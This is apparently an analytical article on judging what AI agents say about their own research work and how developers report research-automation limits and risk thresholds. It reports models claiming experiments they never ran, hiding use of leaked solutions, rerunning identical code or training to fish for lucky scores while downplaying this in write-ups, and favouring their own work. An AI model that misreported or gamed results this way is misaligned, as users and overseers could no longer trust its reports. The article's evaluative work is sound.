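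Nearly all the forecasters were also coauthors. Forecasts from outsiders who expect agents to succeed would be a stronger check, especially if both sides wrote down before the run what result would change their minds.

Collaborators who disagree can also expose choices hidden in a definition. Some team members thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to cheating. The core team counted a paper as cheating only if it won a high score by deceiving the reviewer about an unsupported result, and by that definition found no significant cheating. Readers who prefer the broader definition can apply it to the public logs of the Personas run.

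## Testing what models say about their own work

Few people will read six days of logs, so most readers of an agent's research will see only the paper and perhaps a short report on what the agent did. They can treat both as testimony, which may be accurate but needs other evidence to confirm it.

An agent describes its own work at several points in a project, and each kind of statement needs a different check.

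| Statement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | "I have an 80% chance of fixing this bug" | Let the agent try many such tasks and compare its forecasts with the results |
| Completion claim after it | "All the experiments ran" | Compare the claim with the logs and files, and rerun some of the work |
| Review of its own draft | "Weak Reject: the sample is too small" | Have experts review the same draft without seeing the model's review |
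| Limitations section | "We tested only artificial data" | Ask whether the limitation is real, whether others are missing, and whether the agent could have fixed it |

A flat statement that the model can't do something is also a forecast, with a probability of success close to zero.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. Suppose a model says it has a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks, then succeeds on six. Its Brier score, the measure that Kanke used for forecasts of experiments, is

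$$\frac{6 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.33.$$

If it had said 60% every time, it would have scored

$$\frac{6 \times (0.6-1)^2 + 4 \times (0.6-0)^2}{10} = 0.24.$$

Lower scores are better, and the overconfident model scored worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

Saying 60% every time is perfectly calibrated here, but it doesn't help a user find the four failures. Suppose another model says 95% for the six tasks it completes and 85% for the four it fails. It is badly overconfident and scores 0.29, but a user who rejects everything below 90% will keep only the six successful results.

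Evaluators call this ability "discrimination": telling good runs from bad ones. They often measure it by AUROC, the score also used for the hospital alarm, on which guessing gets 0.5.

### How well models predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of the time on 100 programming tasks. One instance of a model attempted each task, and other instances of the same model estimated its chance of success before, during and after the attempt. The estimating instances could read the code but not run it.

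| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident. They were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began, when they had less information, although the differences could be due to chance. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it wasn't sure which exact names a browser engine expected. It raised the estimate to 82% after reading a plausible-looking solution, but the solution failed.

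Models were wrongly pessimistic less often than they were wrongly optimistic. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%. But Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped to 17% three-quarters of the way through its runs, well below its actual success rate. Its confidence had fallen slightly more in the runs that went on to succeed, so a pessimistic estimate was no reason to stop a run.

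Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the share of failed attempts to which they gave a 70% or higher chance of success from 72% to 45%. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed attempts than for successful ones. GPT lowered both about equally, which made it more cautious without helping it identify the failures. For GPT, a simple statistical correction of its original estimates worked better than telling it to look for bugs. Such a correction requires results from many similar tasks, which nobody has for six-day research projects.

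Other measurements show overconfidence too. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that found overconfidence in every model it tested on coding tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before acting. On one benchmark, the large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates did.

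*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. This can't fully explain overconfidence, because models are also overconfident before they start work. Gemini's estimates at that stage averaged 99%.

### Claims that the work is finished

Anthropic measures false reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. An automated classifier searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On tasks shared by several models, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. In a separate audit of about 4,100 simulated sessions, another Claude model judged that the new model also made fewer false claims of completion than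 earlier ones.

These rates are tiny compared with *Into the Unknown*, where half of the submissions claimed work that the agent hadn't completed. One reason is that Anthropic designed its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it misses others. Research projects also contain many more opportunities for a false claim. If a project has 300 subtasks and each has an independent 0.18% chance of ending in a false report, the chance of at least one is

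$$1 - 0.9982^{300} \approx 0.42.$$

The card also describes an early version of Mythos 5.1 that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that, in its test runs, the second version "wins decisively". The session had no tool for running code, so there had been no test runs. A method for translating a model's internal activity into words produced the description "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". Such translations can be wrong, but a reader can catch this error without one by checking whether the agent had any way of doing what it reported.

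A report can also mislead by leaving something out. Anthropic gave models programming tasks whose solutions were already in the project's files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user.

Owen and Bye found similar omissions when they asked agents to invent a training technique as good as a recent human-made one. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made little progress, so they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced better scores. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the new technique has no effect.

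Fable 5 described its reruns in the log as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention reruns at all. Both write-ups described their techniques in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves.

According to Maier, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment publicly corrected their own claims before publication without being told to. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. These figures don't show what share of their errors agents catch, because the other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may have missed their mistakes.

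A warning about a specific problem can help an agent find errors in its own work. After the editor of the agents' journal warned about gaps between code and claims, another agent took 100 seconds to audit its own submission, find leaked benchmark answers and withdraw the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

### How the agents reviewed their own drafts

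In the six-day projects that ended in two rejections, each agent could send its paper to a reviewer, another instance of the same model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. Kirgis and colleagues report that the reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision. One agent received ten "Weak Rejects".

The reviewer also found many of the problems that the human experts found later.

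| The expert's criticism | The agent's own final review |
|---|---|
| Personas: the agent apparently picked its traits by hand | "the friendliest possible case" |
| Personas: counting words is a potentially circular measure | "how does a fixed lexicon measure verbosity rather than topic?" |
| Personas: the writing is dense and heavily hedged | "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers" |
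| TabPFN: a few failed signals can't show that none would work | "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage" |
| TabPFN: the paper makes no original positive contribution | "largely confirms an existing prior" |

The reviewer's verdicts were milder than the experts', but the agents did act on some of the criticism. After its first review, the Personas agent ran stronger experiments the reviewer had requested. One of them compared the agent's method with a rival given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Requests for specific experiments could therefore change the findings, but when the reviewer questioned the data or the whole approach, the agents only added caveats until they could describe the paper as "honest".

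### Why an accurate list of limitations didn't improve the work

The TabPFN agent claimed that no signal from inside the model could work, but it had tried only six. A caveat limiting the result to those six makes the claim accurate but still leaves the hospital without an alarm. To answer the research question, the agent needed new signals, better data or a different approach. All of these take much more work than adding a caveat, and the agent had enough money left for that work.

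The reviews also listed the most serious flaws among many small ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. An agent that fixes nine small problems and adds a caveat about the tenth appears to have answered its reviewer, even if the tenth makes the paper worthless. Both agents cited the Stanford reviewer's lenient verdict in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher verdicts might have shown the agents that they needed to change direction. That seems plausible, but one agent got ten rejections in a row without starting over, so leniency was probably not the only problem.

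A limitations section can't include a flaw that the agent hasn't noticed. GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its own low token budget for a finding about other models, so it had no reason to list the budget as a limitation. Fable 5 knew why it was repeating its training runs and still hardly mentioned them. A reader can't tell from the paper alone whether an agent missed a flaw or left it out, but the log may show which.

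The most useful question about a listed limitation is whether it could reverse the main conclusion. If it could, and the agent had the time and money to test it, the limitation is unfinished work. Agents in *Into the Unknown* often left such limitations untested. Disclosing a limitation still helps readers, who would otherwise have to find the problem themselves, but it isn't evidence that the agent can do the research.

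### Whether models prefer their own work

In Epoch AI's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with this preference could compare its draft with a good human example and decide that the draft needs no changes.

The preference may come from a model recognising its own work or from liking the style in which models write. Anthropic separated the two by having Claude grade the same transcripts of bad behaviour twice, once labelled as Claude's work and once as the work of another company's model. The Claude label raised Mythos 5.1's scores by 0.1 points out of 10. The effect is small, but the test measures only the label's influence and doesn't cover research papers. A model could ignore the label and still prefer its own way of writing, as the AI reviewers of physics proposals seemed to.

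Self-preference also varies between models. In the programming study, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, while Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. GPT's solutions did work more often, so part of each gap may reflect a real difference in quality. A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

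Models may still be good reviewers in general. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors mostly preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid human experts. An AI judge did too, but the editors' preference is better evidence because an AI judge might be biased toward AI writing. These were reviews of other people's papers, so they don't show how well a model judges its own work.

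Asking a second company's model for its opinion helps less than one might expect. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the programming tasks began on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs in the finished work, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

### Whether training shapes what models say about their abilities

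Developers can train a model to give better forecasts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the result. In two text-based environments, this made the agent's confidence a useful early warning of failure without reducing its success rate. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail.

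This improvement could come from learning which types of task are hard, without any insight into the current attempt. If so, the model's statements could become outdated. For example, if a better scaffold made a hard task easy, the model would still predict failure because that was the right answer in training.

Training can also teach habits that nobody intended. Anthropic found that some of its computer-use tasks had rewarded models for guessing login details, and the models then guessed them on other tasks too. A grader that gives confident reports higher scores could encourage overclaiming in the same way. The text-only referees in the 936-agent experiment objected to many papers that disclosed a weakness, so training on their verdicts might teach agents to hide weaknesses.

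There is also evidence that training doesn't fully explain what models say about themselves. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, Mythos 5.1 often wrote about a possible grader even when the task didn't mention one. But the rate stayed roughly constant throughout, so this stage apparently didn't create the habit. Kaddour and colleagues also cite Lindsey (2026), which found that language models have a limited ability to detect their own internal states. If models have some access to what is happening inside them, their statements about themselves needn't all be phrases learned from training text.

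Instructions can change what a model says without further training. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than most recent Claude models to assert claims it had called false, if the developer told it to and the claim seemed harmless. An instruction to deny an ability might work the same way, although Anthropic's test used claims such as that the moon landing was faked. Anyone testing a model's stated limit should therefore ask about it under several sets of instructions.

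None of these experiments shows why a model might say that it lacks research judgement. To find out, a researcher could train two copies of a model and include many articles about how uncreative AI is in only one copy's training data. If that copy rated its judgement lower but chose experiments just as well as the other, the articles would have changed what it says about itself without changing its research judgement.

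## Reading what developers publish about limits

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 doesn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones. It wrote nearly the same about Mythos Preview in April, based on rather different evidence. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what would count as replacing the researchers and what evidence the company considered.

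### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's own rules for handling severe risks. It includes a capability threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if automating research dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly by fitting two years of progress into one.

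Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, so it counts only acceleration that AI causes. If progress doubled because the company had hired more people or bought more chips, that wouldn't count. Doubling each researcher's output wouldn't be enough either, because Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than that.

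Both conditions are hard to meet. A model that could do the job of every junior researcher but no senior one would fail the first, and it might not speed up progress enough to meet the second. Models "below the threshold" can therefore vary widely in capability, and some would transform a research department.

### A survey of 18 people

By April, Mythos Preview had passed nearly all of the automated research tasks that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous ability, so the company surveyed 18 of its staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its scaffold. The weaknesses they reported included managing week-long ambiguous tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, taste, and checking its own work.

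Anthropic didn't discuss the question with respondents this time, but it suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model. The suspicion is reasonable, because people can easily misread "replace" as "help a lot". But if a company follows up only with the staff who gave high ratings, the count can only go down, so a fair follow-up would also question the people who said no.

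The sample is small, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the respondents. If they were a random sample of a large staff, one yes out of 18 would mean that anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of the staff could plausibly hold that view.

The survey is still fairly useful for the first condition, because it asked about replacing an entry-level engineer, and a model that can't do that can't replace the whole research staff. It is much less useful for the second condition, because a model could greatly speed up progress without being able to take over anyone's job.

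Anthropic thought that possibility unlikely. So much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a narrow skill would have to be extreme to double the pace, and the company expects its staff would notice such a skill.

The decision rested on the judgement of one person, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who drew on conversations with employees and observations of how research was going. Anthropic calls the judgement informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders, because the model does so well on any task precise enough to be a formal test. Every evaluator of open-ended research faces this difficulty, and it means a reader can't tell whether another person with the same evidence would have reached the same conclusion.

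### About 160 reruns of the same code

To show what the officer meant, Anthropic published three cases in which Mythos Preview fell short of the company's researchers. In the most revealing case, a user asked the model to improve the performance of some code. It did so, then ran about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind", "grind2" and "finalgrind", that repeatedly ran identical code.

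Timings vary slightly between runs of the same code, and the model was trying to get a lucky one. Its notes include the line "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". It recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST" even though it had identified the stable median as about 7.58 microseconds.

That record is 1.4% below the median, or about two standard deviations. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single run comes out at least that low about 2.3% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one such run in 160 is

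$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{160} \approx 0.98.$$

The new record is to be expected even if the code hasn't improved, so the median alone was the right result to report.

The model knew enough statistics to see this, since it described the measurement as lucky in its own notes. It was pursuing a better number when the user wanted faster code. Claude Fable 5, a later model, did much the same when it repeated training runs for Owen and Bye, which makes the earlier case harder to dismiss as a one-off.

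In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface rejects two user messages in a row. The model confidently gave two contradictory explanations, supporting the second with an outdated quotation from memory. When the user asked it to test this, a single call showed that the interface accepted both messages. In the last case, the model wrote a tutorial on computer chips. The user caught four factual errors and asked for a "triple-check", which found four more, including a function that doesn't exist.

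In all three cases, the model failed to check something it could easily have checked. However, Anthropic doesn't believe that more feedback or better elicitation would generally solve such problems, which several full-time employees had worked on for months.

Anthropic found the cases by searching internal reports of problems for examples that were both representative and easy to share. Claude helped to find and summarise them, and people checked the results. The cases show that these failures happen, but not how often. The selection probably also favours short episodes that make sense without knowing the project, and published cases in general will tend to under-represent the failures that are hardest to explain to an outsider. None of the three involves choosing a poor research question or pursuing a bad idea for a month, although the staff had named taste as a weakness.

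### From four times the productivity to less than twice the progress

For the second condition, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI is progressing and how much of that speed is due to AI. It uses its own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model, and compares how fast scores have risen recently with how fast they rose before. Anthropic reasons that if progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it.

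With Mythos Preview, the line bent upwards. Its recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic split the data. Most of that range is above 2, so, taken at face value, Anthropic could no longer use the measure to rule anything out and had to explain why it discounted the bend.

Anthropic's most direct argument is that the gains came from human research. The company interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic concedes that this is the argument it can least support in public, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. It adds that the bend in the index reflects whatever went into building Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution would have come from earlier models.

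Anthropic also looked into early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than first thought, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. The company notes that it followed up only on positive claims, which biases the result because it did not look for contributions staff had overlooked.

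The remaining argument is a calculation based on a survey in which Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than they would be with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about 4. Anthropic estimates that this gain speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 2, partly because researchers still need computing power to test ideas at scale. Reaching a factor of 2 this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

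The card doesn't give the number that connects productivity to progress, but a simple model gives an idea of it. Suppose that multiplying researchers' productivity by $u$ multiplies progress by $u^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures how strongly progress depends on their output. If it takes a gain of 40 to double progress, then

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3.$$

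On these assumptions, the model speeds up progress by about 30%. But if $\alpha$ were 0.5, the same survey answers would imply that Anthropic's rate of progress had exactly doubled. The conclusion depends heavily on $\alpha$, and outsiders can't check how the company estimated it.

The survey figure is also unreliable, because people are bad at estimating how long a task would have taken them without help. METR, an outside evaluator whose comments appear in Anthropic's September card, suspects that the staff overestimated. If so, the model was further from the threshold than the calculation suggests.

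Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but wrote that it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Readers who quote the conclusion should also mention the lower confidence.

### What changed between April and September

Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its later cards. In June, it placed Mythos 5 "well below the capability level of our human engineers", in a card that draws on failures from 886 sessions. In July, it wrote that Claude Opus 5 wasn't close to substituting for its research staff.

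By September, Anthropic had stopped running the old automated tasks, and the card for Mythos 5.1 describes failures only in general terms. Anthropic writes that the model often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, exaggerates how complete its work is, fails to verify important claims, ignores key instructions, and sometimes keeps repeating an action that isn't working. It finds these weaknesses milder than in some earlier models, and sees fewer reckless actions.

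The list seems honest and matches what independent testers have found. But it is much harder to tell how serious these problems are than in the case of the 160 reruns, because "exaggerates how complete its work is" could describe an agent that skipped a formatting check or one that invented an experiment.

The card includes a new internal test called CoBench. A model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A model then grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. Anthropic thinks a model capable of fully replacing its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

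CoBench improves on the kernel tasks because its problems are real and come with the clutter of a working company, but like them it is only a rule-out test. It has two weaknesses as evidence for the stated limit. The 85% mark is Anthropic's own estimate of what a replacement would score. Also, somebody had already noticed each problem and decided it was worth solving, so a model that scored 95% might be excellent at troubleshooting but unable to choose what to study next.

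Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, which is a little odd because Anthropic's staff find it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company suggests that Mythos 5.1 tends to run shorter investigations for the same budget of text. So small differences in CoBench scores probably don't mean much, though Anthropic doubts that the shorter investigations changed the absolute score a lot.

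Newer data have made the bend in April easier to interpret. Mythos 5.1 scores 161.98 on Anthropic's index, about as far above the old trend line as other recent models of its class. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump that raised the line without making it steeper. That is consistent with the data, but the evidence is weak because the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 (158.20 to 169.00) includes the central estimates for both Mythos 5 (159.46) and Opus 5 (160.73).

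### The August 2026 Risk Report

Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover all of its models together. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as "low", but it is less confident than before because its most concrete tests are no longer hard enough for its models and it sees early signs of possible acceleration.

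Readers who want to know what Anthropic's AI can do need this report as well as the cards. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the report discusses an internal system, "Model 2", that appears more powerful than the best Mythos model and that Anthropic doesn't plan to release. A statement that Mythos 5.1 can't replace researchers doesn't cover Model 2.

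The public version of the report omits many of the leading indicators of faster research because Anthropic considers them sensitive. The company also warns that its indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. Both gaps affect the second condition of the threshold more than the first. Even so, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind, because Anthropic reveals a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

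It reports that Anthropic believes its own use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but sees no clear signs of dramatic acceleration beyond that rate. If AI is needed just to keep up the pace, the trend line can stay straight even when AI contributes a lot. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 60% of its current rate without AI, perhaps because the easy ideas had run out. AI would then be making research $1/0.6 \approx 1.7$ times as fast as it would otherwise be, but the graph would show no acceleration. This undermines the April card's argument that if no acceleration is visible, AI isn't causing any.

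Anthropic estimates that its research is not yet moving twice as fast as it would in a world without AI. Whenever a developer uses the word "acceleration", readers should check what comparison it is making.

### What "Claude led 26%" measures

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

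At first sight, this is hard to square with a model that isn't close to replacing researchers. But leading a quarter of the work under supervision is compatible with being unable to do most of the rest. It also doesn't imply a doubling of the pace. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude's part took no time at all while everything else went on as before, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of

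$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35.$$

Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and its own work takes time, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

The 26% figure is uncertain because models tend to rate models' work generously, and whether Claude or a person "led" a project can be a matter of judgment. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is more convincing. A constant bias toward Claude would have inflated the February figure too, so it can't explain the rise, though a change in the raters or the method could. If the growth is real, a limit that Anthropic states about its research in one quarter may not hold in the next.

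### Research limits in the biology chapters

Developers also report weak research ability in their assessments of other risks, where a reader interested in AI research might not look. Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could help experts develop new kinds of biological weapons, and it judges Mythos 5.1 to be below this threshold largely because the model is poor at open-ended science.

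Specialists and generalists probed the model for this assessment. Anthropic reports that it reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely proposed an approach that reviewers considered new. It tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. It built on the user's framing instead of challenging it, so weak questions led to weak answers. It also overlooked how errors add up over a project with many steps. Better prompts and scaffolds helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

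This is better evidence about open-ended research than the three failure cases, because experts were judging the quality of ideas and plans. Their complaint about repetitive designs resembles what Tang and Yang measured across 155 research areas. The earlier assessment of Mythos Preview also included a human comparison. Neither biology PhDs using the model nor the model working as an agent produced a plan without critical flaws, whereas experts consistently produced largely workable ones.

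The specialists used a version of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. The company saw similar weaknesses in the ordinary version, but says the difference modestly reduces its confidence. Outside readers cannot see the plans themselves.

### OpenAI's debugging score

OpenAI calls its matching category "AI self-improvement". In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is for fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

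OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High when it released the model in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases this rating on five automated tests: debugging research experiments, writing kernels for OpenAI's own chips, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model through further training, and entering data-science competitions.

In its published reasoning, OpenAI relies mostly on the debugging test, which consists of 41 real bugs from its own research that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI writes that this is below its indicative threshold for High, but the text of the card doesn't give a figure for that threshold.

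That omission matters because the test has only 41 bugs, so each one is worth 2.4 percentage points. The model would have needed to fix one more bug to pass a threshold of 80%, and seven more to pass a threshold of 95%. Even if these bugs were a random sample of those OpenAI's researchers encounter, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 88%.

The small-model test comes with a human comparison. Its score is the fraction by which the agent cuts the training time:

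$$\frac{t_{\text{baseline}} - t_{\text{trial}}}{t_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. OpenAI sensibly cautions that a high score doesn't show that a model could design and run training at the scale of its leading models.

All five tasks are verifiable. None requires the model to choose a research question or decide whether to believe a result, and the self-improvement section includes no staff survey or transcripts of failures. So a low rating on these tests is better evidence about engineering than about research judgement. OpenAI gives a different impression in its marketing, where the launch post describes the same model as having "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" on the most demanding professional work.

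The limit didn't last long. On 17 November, 75 days after the Astra card, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below that level. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess the High level and the results that are only informational in separate sections, so it is easier to see what the decision depended on.

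If OpenAI still defines High as it did in 2025, this rating doesn't conflict with the model's failure to meet Epoch AI's employee standard. A model can help a researcher who directs it as much as a mid-career engineer would, but still be unable to finish a research report that an employer would accept.

### Thresholds that aren't comparable

Google DeepMind has similar thresholds. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The framework gives no number for "substantially". "Any team" could mean every team or just one, and a model might be able to replace a small group that optimises kernels long before it could replace the rest.

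| Threshold | Replacing people | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | Acts like a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | No figure |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Any team that works on improving AI | "Substantially", compared with historical rates |
| Anthropic (2026) | All research scientists and engineers | About 2 times, caused by AI |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | A superhuman research agent | About 5 times the 2024 pace, for several months |

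OpenAI's High level for AI research is much easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold, so the same model could be above the first and far below the second. In late 2026, OpenAI's model had crossed its developer's threshold and Anthropic's hadn't, but this didn't show that OpenAI's model had overtaken Anthropic's at AI research. The Anthropic model did better on Epoch AI's tests of real work.

The kinds of evidence differ as much as the thresholds.

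| | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for the decision | One officer's judgement of daily use | Daily use and internal measures of progress | Five automated tests |
| Score that would count as too high | None for replacing staff | 85% on CoBench | An indicative threshold without a figure in the text |
| Views of staff | Survey of 18 | General observations | None |
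| Examples of failure | Three, with excerpts | Described without examples | None |

OpenAI's approach leaves less room for interpretation once the company has set a threshold, and its upgrade of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that it doesn't just raise the threshold to keep each new model below it. Anthropic's approach comes closer to assessing the abilities that matter in open-ended research, but a company that relies on judgement can always find another reason why a model falls short. The strongest document would combine a score fixed in advance with detailed cases, including some in which the model did better than the staff expected.

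Readers can currently check only parts of the reasoning. They can recalculate what 160 reruns would produce by chance, or notice that a survey about entry-level jobs is weak evidence about the pace of progress. They can't inspect the bugs, the interviews or the value of $\alpha$.

Trying the model directly may not settle the matter either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately limited how well the model helps with requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison (2026) quotes the relevant passage from the system card in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. An outsider who asks Fable 5 to design a large training run and gets a mediocre plan could be seeing a real limit of the model or the effect of this restriction.

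## Allowing for developers' incentives

The Fable 5 system card gave two reasons for limiting the model's help with AI development. Anthropic was concerned that recent models can speed up their own development, and its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. Willison notes that the company walked back the policy after an outcry from researchers. He quotes one critic, Jeremy Howard, who complained that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for research while restricting everyone else.

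The safety and commercial reasons led to the same policy, so a reader can't tell from the policy which mattered more. Most claims about research ability raise this problem. Sometimes a company's own words document a motive, but more often a reader knows only that the company had an incentive and has to infer whether it acted on it.

### What a developer gains or loses

Customers and investors reward a developer for seeming ahead. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". When Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that the company was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. Sacra, citing Anthropic's later filing, puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

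The investor motive is partly documented in Anthropic's case. In a November video for prospective shareholders, which Willison transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. He says rivals will find this advantage hard to copy, and predicts that Claude will be able to make such discoveries "entirely by itself". The company is therefore presenting self-improving AI as a reason to buy its shares. It may plausibly want to impress recruits too, but none of these documents shows that this influenced a claim.

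A high rating can also bring extra work and restrictions for the developer. When OpenAI realised that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack ability, it encrypted the model's files, monitored all its tool use inside the company, and paused any work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring customers' use takes significant computing power. Governments may also restrict access. In June, a government access process limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Claude Fable 5 was off the public market at the time because of a US export-control directive.

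The expensive precautions for Astra came from its cyber ability, not its research ability, so it is only an inference that a developer would expect similar treatment, and public alarm, if it announced a model that could replace its researchers. Developers also don't always give in to this pressure. OpenAI gave Astra the cyber rating despite the expense, and in November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement. The second rating may have added little expense because OpenAI had already tightened security for cyber reasons.

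Other pressures favour accuracy. In the United States, investors can sue a company over materially false statements in its filing for a public offering. A 2025 California law, SB 53, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Customers quickly find out when a model can't do what its developer promised at launch. Employees also know the facts, and some will publicly put a claim in context, as an OpenAI employee did in July.

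### Talk that nobody can check

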